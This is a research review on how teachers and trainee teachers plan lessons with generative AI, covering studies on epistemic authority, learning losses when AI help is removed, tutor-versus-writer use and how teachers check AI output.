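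Trainees also have less experience to compare an AI's plan with. Pang, Zuo and Li (2026), in *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, argue that a fluent, complete plan can set the teaching problem, its solution and the criteria for judging it before a novice has formed a view. In the fractions plan, children who think bigger digits make a bigger fraction can still get full marks in the quiz, so the lesson can seem to have worked when it hasn't. An experienced teacher may notice this because they remember a child who insisted that 1/5 was more than 1/3, but a trainee may have only the plan to go on.

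Knowing the mathematics doesn't seem to be enough for trainee teachers to spot flaws in an AI's explanation of it. Pang and colleagues tested 42 third-year trainee mathematics teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees averaged 7.23 out of 8 on questions about slope and functions, which they would have to teach. They then evaluated three explanations written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which the researchers had chosen because each contained a flaw. On this part they averaged 3.93 out of 9. A superficial criticism of each explanation would have earned 3 points, and finding a substantive mathematical problem in each would have earned 6. The gap between the two scores is only suggestive, because the two parts may not have been equally hard.

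### Five trainees and 34 decisions

Pang and colleagues then picked five of the 42, with a range of scores, and on 17 March 2026 observed each of them planning a mathematics lesson. The trainees were 21 or 22 years old, had spent two weeks observing in schools and had no formal instruction in planning with AI. Three used Doubao and two used DeepSeek, both Chinese chatbots, in their free web versions. The researchers didn't note which models these ran on. They recorded the screens and encouraged the trainees to talk while they worked. About two weeks later, they replayed selected moments and asked what the trainees had been thinking.

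The researchers identified 34 decisions that would affect what pupils encountered or what the teacher did. For each one, they asked where the idea came from, what the trainee did with it and why, and whether the decision reached the written plan. They used the answers to judge who held "epistemic authority", meaning who or what determined the knowledge that went into the lesson. Trainees retained authority when they acted on a reason that didn't depend on trusting the AI, even if its wording stayed in the plan. They shared authority when they set limits or made the choice but the AI supplied the substance or the confirmation. They ceded authority when they adopted AI material without evaluating it, or noticed a problem without fixing it.

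| What the trainee did | Retained | Shared | Ceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI to refine its output | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Deleted AI material | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt part of the plan | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified part of the plan | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asked the AI to check itself | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Accepted or copied | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Noticed a problem but did not act | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All decisions | 16 | 12 | 6 |

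No trainee behaved the same way throughout. One, T1, asked Doubao for a lesson on parallelograms, scrolled through the answer once and pasted all of it into her document. She wrote afterwards that she had been "not very sure that it was a good design" but accepted it. Later she noticed that the plan didn't anticipate what pupils might say, and had Doubao fill the gap. She then did some real lesson design herself. The plan had the teacher demonstrate two proofs, but since both depend on congruent triangles, she changed it so that the teacher would prove the first property and the pupils would attempt the second themselves.

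T3, by contrast, decided the structure himself. He divided his lesson into four parts before he opened the chat, then had DeepSeek fill them in one at a time. Near the end, he was short of time and didn't know how to design a hands-on activity, so after hesitating for a long time he used the AI's.

When trainees contested the AI's output, they often cut material from it. T5 merged examples with exercises because they wouldn't all fit in one lesson, and removed the minute-by-minute timings because classrooms are unpredictable. T4 moved a hard problem to a later lesson so that most pupils could follow the first one. Both trainees could give reasons for these modest changes.

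Two other cases are more worrying. While planning a lesson on slope, T2 was right to question whether some of DeepSeek's material belonged in a later school year, but she settled the matter by asking DeepSeek. T3 did much the same when he suspected that its knowledge of the curriculum was out of date. A textbook or the official curriculum would have given them an independent answer. Both trainees used DeepSeek, so the tool may have contributed to the habit.

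T4 noticed that his plan listed wrong answers pupils might give but didn't say how the teacher should respond to them. He said so aloud and meant to come back to it, but submitted the plan unchanged. He later thought he had probably forgotten. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed this, because he could truthfully have answered that he evaluates AI output critically.

The trainees ceded only six of the 34 decisions, and T4's three seem to reflect a bad memory more than deference to the AI. But the count is a poor guide to how much of each lesson came from the AI unexamined. T1 pasted in an entire plan, which counts as one decision, the same as another trainee deleting one example, and the parts she never touched again add nothing to the total. The trainees also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. The categories take some interpretation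 too, and a second researcher who coded the decisions independently agreed on who held authority in 76% of cases.

The study is more convincing on the narrower point that how much trainees interact with the AI is a bad measure of their judgement. When trainees asked the AI to refine something, they were twice as likely to share authority with it as to retain authority themselves. The Turkish researchers took short conversations as a sign that teachers accepted what the AI gave them, but long conversations wouldn't have been good evidence that the teachers were thinking.

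Pang and colleagues suggest that trainees write down the mathematical goal and one likely difficulty before prompting the AI, record their reasons for important decisions, check facts outside the AI and, before submitting, revisit every concern they voiced. They also suggest that tutors give feedback on the record of decisions as well as on the plan. Nobody has tested these suggestions together. Writing down the goal and a likely difficulty first may not always be enough, since T3 had his own framework but still took the AI's activity when time was short and he didn't know how to design one.

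### A chemistry course with and without AI

Pang and colleagues didn't test whether planning with AI made the trainees better or worse at planning. *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It compared two existing classes of second-year trainee chemistry teachers at a university in Chongqing, China, in spring 2025. The 52 trainees, 26 in each class, took the same 11-week lesson design course with the same instructor. One class could use AI for its coursework but got no guidance on how to use it. The other could use only the instructor's materials. The paper doesn't name the AI tools, and any model from that spring is now well out of date.

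In the first week, everyone wrote a lesson plan in class without AI. In the last week, everyone wrote another, and the AI class could use AI. After adjustment for first-week scores, the AI class averaged 81.87 and the other class 86.54, a large and statistically significant difference (about 0.7 SD, p = 0.006). Both classes improved a lot, by roughly 20 and 23 points.

This result is surprising because the AI class had everything the other class had, plus a chatbot that trainees could have ignored if they found it useless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompting the chatbot and adjusting its output took attention away from the principles the instructor was teaching. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because they report no record of the trainees' conversations with the chatbot.

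The way the plans were marked could also explain the result. Two markers, one of them the course instructor, marked the plans class by class, so at least one marker could tell which plans came from the AI class. The other class had used only the instructor's materials, so its plans may have matched what the instructor wanted without being any better for pupils. Zhang and colleagues accept that a mismatch with the instructor's standards may have contributed. The trial also had only two classes. The p-value treats the 52 trainees as independent, but if one class happened to be keener or had a better working atmosphere, that difference could not be separated from the effect of AI.

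The final test also doesn't measure what the AI class could do alone, because its members could use AI in it. Their average of about 82 fits two explanations. If they would have averaged 87 without AI, they had learnt as much as everybody else, and using AI in the test made their plans worse. If they would have averaged 75, they had learnt much less, and AI made up part of the difference. A tutor would want to respond quite differently in each case. A second plan, written without AI, would have shown which explanation was right. The AI class might well score higher with a current model, but that score wouldn't show how much they had learnt either.

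Both classes in the trial also had to answer two reflective questions about the week's topic at the end of each session, so the comparison can't show whether such questions protect trainees' thinking. The AI class still fell behind the other class despite the questions. Its trainees could have AI answer them, and so could submit a thoughtful reflection every week without having reflected. Zhang and colleagues don't report any analysis of the answers, so it's unclear how many did this.

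The two classes gave themselves almost identical questionnaire ratings at the end, 4.05 out of 5 for critical thinking and 4.15 for regulating their own learning. This is weak evidence that AI left those abilities unharmed. Neither class's ratings had changed significantly over 11 weeks in which their lesson plans improved greatly, so the questionnaires may be insensitive to change. Most trainees will say, for example, that they try to understand things from different perspectives, which is one of the questionnaire items. Ratings for readiness to use AI in teaching rose by about the same amount in both classes, although the class that couldn't use AI in the course could still use it during the rest of the week.

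### Whether guidance changes the result

Zhang and colleagues stress that their result applies to AI used without guidance. They cite other studies in which AI seemed to help trainees design lessons when the course combined it with concept maps, mind maps or peer assessment. In another study they cite, trainees with support for reflection reviewed and revised the AI's output, while those without training mostly just extracted it. Given these studies, the result from one course in Chongqing is not enough to conclude that AI is bad for trainees.

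The cause of the gains is less clear. Trainees who assess one another's lesson plans will probably improve with or without a chatbot. If a course introduces AI and peer assessment together and produces better plans than an ordinary course, the AI might account for all of the difference or none of it. To find out, researchers would need to compare four groups: AI with guidance, AI alone, guidance alone, and neither. They would also need to define "guidance", which could mean anything from lessons in prompt writing to a chatbot that answers the trainee's question with another question.

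*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 53 trainee chemistry teachers in two existing classes over 11 weeks in spring 2025. In flipped learning, students study new material before class and use class time for discussion and practice. Before each of nine sessions, the instructor gave both classes the same three or four guiding questions. One class of 24 prepared its answers with AI tools of the trainees' choice, after brief advice on how to ask questions and follow up, and handed in screenshots. The other class of 29 prepared from readings. The class sessions were the same for both groups.

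The guidance didn't rescue the AI class. It finished further behind than the unguided class in the other trial had.

| Course | How the class worked | First plan | Final plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on AI | With AI allowed | 61.8 | 81.5 | 19.7 |
| No guidance on AI | Without AI | 64.0 | 86.9 | 22.9 |
| Flipped, with guiding questions | Prepared with AI | 65.2 | 79.5 | 14.3 |
| Flipped, with guiding questions | Prepared from readings | 64.5 | 87.2 | 22.7 |

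The guided AI class gained less than the unguided one. The two classes were in different trials, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that the unguided class would have gained more with such light guidance.

The readings are the most likely reason for the gap. They included curriculum standards, writing on lesson design and exemplary lessons, so the class that read them had repeatedly seen what a good plan looks like. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a well-chosen reading list, which is a demanding standard. It doesn't show that AI would harm trainees who also did the reading, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding a group that gets both. They don't say whether trainees could use AI for the final plan, so it is unclear, as with the unguided course, how well the trainees could plan without it.

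The AI class wrote weaker lesson plans but liked the course more, with an average attitude score of 4.72 out of 5 against 4.52 in the other class. A course evaluation based on how trainees felt would have favoured the AI version.

The two chemistry trials shouldn't count as fully separate evidence, because they share three authors, a term, a year group and the seven dimensions used to mark plans. A trial elsewhere, with outside markers and a final plan written without AI, would be more useful than another of the same design.

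### Dependency, and doubts about whose plan it is

Even if a course bars AI for 90 minutes a week, trainees form their habits in the rest of their time. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Addicted to AI?*, surveyed 565 education students in Chinese teacher-training programmes, all of whom had used generative AI. 79% agreed that it had become indispensable to their learning, 54% said their first reaction to a task was to ask AI, 44% said they gave it even tasks they could do themselves, and 31% said they couldn't be bothered to verify its conclusions. One of the five students the researchers interviewed had AI write even his self-criticism essays, which have little purpose other than reflection.

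These figures describe studying in general, not lesson planning. About 60% of the respondents were first-years, who may have planned few lessons. Students forwarded the survey to one another, mostly in one province, so the percentages may not hold for Chinese trainees as a whole, let alone trainees elsewhere.

Among the students, 44% worried that long-term reliance on AI would erode their teaching ability, and 47% wanted to use it less. Telling trainees that over-reliance is a risk may therefore not achieve much, because many of them already think so.

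In *Is It Mine or Not Mine?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 239 trainee teachers in eastern China how much they worried that lessons designed with AI weren't really their own and that their ability to design lessons alone was declining. Trainees who depended more on AI worried more. After allowing for anxiety about AI and for impulsivity, a trainee one standard deviation higher on dependency tended to be about half a standard deviation higher on worry (standardised coefficient 0.47). The link remained when the researchers also accounted for how often trainees used AI, so the worry seems to be related more to relying on AI by default than to using it often.

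The survey can't show that dependency on AI makes trainees lose ownership of their plans. Each trainee answered only once, and those who already doubt that they can plan a lesson may turn to AI because of the doubt. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the causal direction reversed would fit their data equally well. A difficult term could also cause both the dependency and the worry, by leaving a trainee with little time and little confidence. Some of the questions about worry mention reliance on AI, which alone may account for a little of the correlation. The survey also measured worry rather than planning ability, and a trainee might worry a great deal and still plan well alone, or have lost the ability without noticing.

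Su and colleagues suggest that teacher educators could use this worry as an early warning. But in their own results, impulsive trainees depended more on AI and were, on balance, no more worried than other trainees. If that finding holds up, looking for worry would miss some of the trainees the warning was meant to identify.

The same limits apply to Jiang and Wang's findings about who becomes dependent. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor (0.40), followed by treating AI as a companion (0.28). Students who rated their own AI literacy highly were slightly less dependent (−0.19). Jiang and Wang conclude that courses should put self-regulation ahead of AI literacy, a reasonable hypothesis. But almost everyone rated their literacy highly, and a test of what they knew might have predicted dependency better.

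### A year of school placements in Cork

On a school placement, trainees teach their plans to actual pupils, so a bad plan has consequences beyond a coursework mark. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Professional Learning in Initial Teacher Education*, Neville, Chadwick and Conlon (2026) studied trainees on a master's programme at University College Cork in Ireland during 2025–26. They surveyed trainees in September and May and ran focus groups. They also set first-years in three subject areas an assignment to generate a lesson plan with Microsoft Copilot, adapt it and reflect on the process. In April, six trainees reviewed their assignments and discussed their decisions.

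The trainees mostly used AI to make materials and plan lessons, and much less often to write reflections. They valued its help in getting started but found many faults with it. One said it had invented learning outcomes, and others complained about plans that didn't suit Irish schools. A tutor remembered a worksheet that was "Americanised" when it should have been "Mallowised", after Mallow, a town in County Cork.

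Over the year, trainees' average confidence in using AI for teaching rose from 3.31 to 3.67 out of 5. Their confidence in reflecting on their own use of it started lower and rose less, from 2.83 to 2.99. About 140 trainees answered in September but only 79 in May, and the researchers compared group averages without following individuals, so some of the change may come from differences in who replied. There was also no comparison group, so a year of classroom experience could explain some or all of the rise.

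The trainees were much surer of their ability to evaluate AI output, rating it at 4.13 out of 5 in May. But they averaged only about 3, on a scale from −16 to +16, when judging eight true-or-false statements about how AI works. This contrast is another reason to be careful with self-ratings, although knowing how a language model works isn't the same as spotting a bad lesson plan.

The tutors were less impressed than the trainees. Only nine answered the May survey, and five of them reported over-reliance as a moderate or significant concern. One found that the language in some reflective writing seemed detached from the personal stance trainees usually take. University staff who read transcripts of the April discussions thought the transcripts might make trainees' use of AI look more consistently responsible than it was. This seems likely, because trainees discussing an assignment with their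 own university's researchers have good reason to emphasise how carefully they checked things.

It is unclear how a year of planning lessons with AI affects trainees' confidence. Neville and colleagues review research in which trainees on AI-supported internships reported more confidence and less anxiety about becoming teachers than those on ordinary internships. They also review research in which some trainees came to treat AI as the expert and to value their own knowledge less. In Cork, a trainee language teacher said, "the more I use it, I feel like the less confident I'm becoming." One remark can't establish a trend, and nobody observed lessons to see whether the trainee's teaching had suffered.

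Trainees on placement have a mentor who can judge their lesson plans. At a workshop for trainees and the schoolteachers who mentor them, one participant pointed out that a trainee may not know whether the AI's suggestions are right, and called the mentor the failsafe. A good mentor will catch an unsuitable plan whoever wrote it, but will find it harder to tell whether the trainee understands a suitable one, particularly if the trainee hasn't mentioned using AI. The Cork staff had already come across work in which trainees had used AI without saying so.

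## What happens to skill when AI help is taken away

To find out whether AI has changed what people can do, researchers have to let them work with it, then test them without it and compare them with a group that never had it. None of the trials of teachers and trainees described so far clearly did this. The trainee chemistry teachers who could use AI in their course could also use it for their final lesson plan, and the Turkish trial tested the teachers' students instead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of everyday AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether anyone is learning. The best evidence therefore comes from students, software engineers and doctors.

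People can do better work with AI and still learn less, because AI can supply a finished product without the learning that comes from making it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, model this with a student who reads about a topic and writes an essay on it. The student learns from both, and knowing more improves the essay. If AI writes the essay, the student misses the writing practice and has less reason to read, because extra knowledge no longer improves what they hand in. But AI can also explain the topic, so that the student learns more from each minute of reading, and the net effect on learning could therefore be positive or negative.

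In most of these experiments, "loss" means that people learnt less than they would have without AI. Much less research has examined whether people lose skills they already had, which is the bigger worry for experienced teachers.

### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which tested nearly a thousand students in mathematics at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. One of the researchers, Sungu, later studied Turkish teachers. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

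Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. The table adds the effects estimated in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* to the average marks of the classes without AI.

| What students had during practice | Practice mark, out of 100 | Exam mark without AI, out of 100 |
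|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base lowered exam marks by 5.4 points, which is 17% of the comparison group's average and about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but made no detectable difference to exam marks. Both tools would have looked successful if judged by practice marks alone. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learnt less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

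Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base students had mainly used GPT-4 as a crutch. They also considered whether it had taught students mistakes. GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", and most of its errors were in the reasoning. But GPT Base students didn't do noticeably worse on exam problems when GPT-4 was prone to reasoning errors on the matching practice problem.

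It is less clear which part of GPT Tutor prevented the harm. It withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions and notes from the school's teachers about common mistakes and how to respond to them. Those notes are what Shulman called pedagogical content knowledge, and a chatbot that only withholds answers would lack them.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a newer experiment suggests that accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems and gave some of them OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had supplied GPT-5 with each solution, so participants could get a correct answer just by asking. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everybody did three more problems alone.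 Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had been given AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't.

An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%. The six-point gap is the better estimate because, in the earlier version, the researchers excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that screening by asking it for the answers.

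Performance seemed to depend on how people had used GPT-5. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The answer-seekers also skipped more problems than the comparison group (13% against 7%), even though there was no penalty for a wrong guess. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of persistence. It may also reflect irritation at losing a useful tool, since pay didn't depend on correct answers.

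However, these groups chose how to use the AI, so they may already have differed in ways that affected their results. The 37 people who had access to GPT-5 but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the comparison group, though neither group had used any help. Unless that was luck, people who decline to use AI are different to begin with. The answer-seekers may be different too. All the groups did about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those problems might not have detected such a difference.

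### AI as tutor and AI as writer

A person can use a chatbot as a tutor, which explains something while they still do the work, or as a writer, which produces the work for them. They can switch between the two within a minute using the same chatbot, so the difference lies in how they use it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, which is a collection of ready-made code. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used the Python language at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to build two features. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

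The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, but in relative terms the AI group scored about a quarter lower, a larger drop than the 17% in the Turkish school. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Scores differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them, and Anthropic suggests this is how they learnt the skill.

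The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles.

| How engineers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
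| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

With two to seven people in each row, the exact scores mean little, and better engineers may have asked better questions. Still, the group that kept going back to the AI for fixes asked a lot of questions, took the longest and scored the lowest. Pang's trainee teachers likewise showed that a long exchange with AI is poor evidence of independent thinking. Most engineers in the three better groups scored only about as well as people who had no AI, so asking for explanations seems to have prevented a loss more than it produced a gain.

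Contractor and Reyes did find a gain from access to AI. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in half of the rooms could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, however they liked. Those in the other rooms had ordinary sources such as Wikipedia and the college library. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), although that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

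The same-day result is harder to interpret because students in the AI rooms were also more likely to break the rules during the test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the later result is more trustworthy in that respect, though less precise.

Contractor and Reyes then compared students by what they had asked ChatGPT to do. The figures are in standard deviations above or below the students without AI.

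| How students used AI | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test on the day | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| As both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| As a writer | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This group had only about six students, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Students who used ChatGPT as both a tutor and a writer kept about as much as those who used it only as a tutor. Perhaps having AI write a draft does little harm if the person also works to understand the material, as the two engineers with the best quiz scores did.

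Researchers have to assign the style of use to show that it causes the difference. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests than people who used the same AI freely, with most gains between 0.13 and 0.22 SD. In one of the others, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. This is decent evidence that steering can help, though advice alone may not be enough.

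Across 14 other studies that tested learners without AI afterwards, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD, so the evidence does not show that AI usually makes people worse on their own. But many experiments in this field test specially designed tutoring systems, and some compare AI with active alternatives, such as human tutoring or note-taking, rather than ordinary study. The average is therefore weak evidence about the effects of ordinary chatbots.

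Middlebury students gained from a plain chatbot while engineers and Turkish students lost, probably in part because the tests measured different things. The Middlebury test covered facts and mechanisms, which a chatbot can explain. Solving a mathematics problem or finding a bug takes practice, and an answer from AI replaces that practice. The incentives also differed. The engineers knew a quiz was coming but were told to work as fast as they could. Middlebury students had little else to do with their 35 minutes, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. Contractor and Reyes warn that in ordinary coursework many students probably use AI to save time. Teachers planning lessons on a Sunday evening probably do too.

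### Losing a skill one already has

The main evidence that AI can weaken an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software, a much narrower kind of AI than a chatbot, marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021, and their doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

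*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned the skill well before the software arrived.

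But the study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. More of them were men in the later period, which can't explain the fall, because men were more likely to have adenomas, but other differences might. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients went without the software. If staff tended to use it on higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, so they may have become quicker rather than less able. The fall didn't extend to the most serious findings. The average number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, and doctors found cancer in six patients in the earlier period and eight in the later one.

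A more recent study in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

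| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, they still found slightly more than at the start, but this difference almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. A few of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained a year or more of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors seem more comparable to the Polish ones, and the estimate for them is precise enough to make a fall as large as Poland's unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

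Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. In another experiment, people's eyes moved less across the screen when software marked polyps. A doctor who gets that help every other day might keep looking that way on the days without it, and recover once the help stops for good. If so, the Polish result would reflect a habit of attention more than a lost skill. The Norwegian doctors may also have had nothing to lose, because the experienced ones never found more with the software and may have paid it little attention.

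### How much applies to experienced teachers

A teacher who has taught fractions for 15 years already knows that some children think 1/5 is bigger than 1/3. The Turkish students and the engineers were learning something new, so their results don't show that this teacher will forget this by having AI write worksheets. Anthropic raises the possibility that AI speeds up work programmers already know how to do but hinders them from learning new things.

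But experienced teachers still have to learn new things. A biology teacher who has to cover physics is closer to a novice than an expert, and so is anyone in the first year of a new curriculum. Having AI write the lesson is riskiest in these cases, which are also when a finished lesson is most tempting. Asking a chatbot to explain the physics and then planning the lesson oneself is closer to what worked at Middlebury.

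Experience may also help people learn from AI's drafts. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers were also trained to use the tool, which may account for part of the gain. Senior lawyers could plausibly tell which of the AI's ideas were worth remembering. A similar ability in stronger teachers could explain why their students did no worse in the Turkish trial, but nobody tested what those teachers had learnt.

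Sungu sees a direct parallel between his two Turkish studies. FutureEd quotes him as saying that students use AI as "an answer machine" and that teachers may be using it as a machine for generating materials. The habits look alike, but a student who copies an answer misses practice needed for the exam, while a teacher who takes a worksheet from AI still has to teach the lesson and see what the children make of it. Teachers learn partly from this, so they could well lose less skill than students do.

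Occasional use is probably safer than constant use because the teacher keeps practising. Most English teachers had planned their most recent lesson without AI. But the Polish doctors also kept doing examinations unaided, so if that result is real, regular practice was not enough to protect their skill. It is hard to say how far the comparison applies to teachers, because spotting a polyp takes a moment's attention while planning a lesson takes deliberate thought.

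A trial with experienced teachers could settle much of this. Researchers could give some of the teachers an AI planning tool for a year, then ask all of them to plan two lessons without it, one on a familiar topic and one on a topic they had never taught. The researchers could also show the teachers a quiz like the one in which every fraction has the same denominator, and ask which pupils would get full marks without understanding fractions.

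## How teachers check and change what AI produces

A teacher can read every word of an AI's quiz without checking it. In *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), the education researcher Royce Sadler wrote that to judge and improve a piece of work, a person has to hold a standard it should meet, compare the work with that standard, and act on the difference. Sadler was writing about students assessing their own work. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) applies his idea to teachers who get work from AI.

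A good standard for the fractions quiz would be that a child who thinks bigger digits make a bigger fraction shouldn't get full marks. The teacher compares the quiz with this standard by answering as that child would, then replaces a question so that the quiz meets it. A proofreader also compares the quiz with a standard, but a different one, which the quiz already meets.

### How checking fails

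Without subject knowledge, teachers have no standard of their own for checking what AI produces. One science teacher in the study by Farooq and colleagues used AI to prepare an unfamiliar topic, differentiation, for the IGCSE, an international exam usually taken at 16. The lesson failed twice and worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI only after understanding the topic. Knowing the content isn't always enough, since the Chinese trainees who did well on slope and functions still missed most of the flaws in an AI's explanations.

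Teachers who don't know their pupils can miss a different kind of problem. A biology teacher in the same study had AI analyse students' marks question by question, but wouldn't let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital. The marks didn't show that the student had been ill. A substitute teacher who didn't know about the illness would have had no reason to question the analysis.

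When time is short, teachers probably cut back on the comparison. It takes a minute or two to answer five questions as a confused child would, and a teacher who knows what to look for may still skip this on the fourth quiz of the evening. Teachers may also notice a problem and leave it unfixed. One of the Chinese trainees noticed a gap in his plan, said so aloud and then forgot to fix it. Others may see that something is wrong but not know how to improve it.

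The teacher's standard can also be mistaken. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* that some teachers believe ideas about learning that the evidence doesn't support, such as the idea that each pupil has a "learning style". A teacher who rewrites a sound explanation to suit "visual learners" has completed all three of Sadler's steps but may have made the explanation worse.

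### What teachers in Punjab would hand over

Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. Six of the teachers taught in government schools, five in private schools, one in a charity-run school and one in a vocational institute. The teachers used ChatGPT, Gemini and some schools' own planning tools, so the findings aren't specific to one model. For each of twelve tasks, one researcher coded how much each teacher would let AI do. The table gives the number of teachers for six of the tasks.

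| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | A draft or more | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Feedback on students' work | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Farooq and colleagues argue that teachers hand over part of their work to AI when they can check the result against an outside standard, such as a textbook or marking scheme. For example, they can check a lesson plan's activities against the syllabus. They set the objectives themselves because they use them to check the rest of the lesson.

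The finding about objectives is weaker than the table suggests, because the interviewers asked teachers about using AI to *format* lesson objectives. Teachers who were happy with that might also have accepted a draft. Five of the nine teachers who accepted help with planning also accepted plans that were substantially or nearly finished. Chatbots usually include objectives in a lesson plan, so the AI probably wrote at least the first version of these teachers' objectives unless they typed in their own.

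Marking doesn't fit the explanation as well, as Farooq and colleagues accept. A quiz with an answer key has about as clear a standard as anything in teaching, yet only one of the six government-school teachers would let AI draft the marking or do more, compared with four of the five in private schools. Teachers who refused said that students expect marking to show the teacher's own effort. Effort and care may also be why eleven teachers kept AI out of encouraging students. The two who accepted AI's wording for encouragement either told the AI what they knew of the student's situation first or judged its suggestions against that knowledge.

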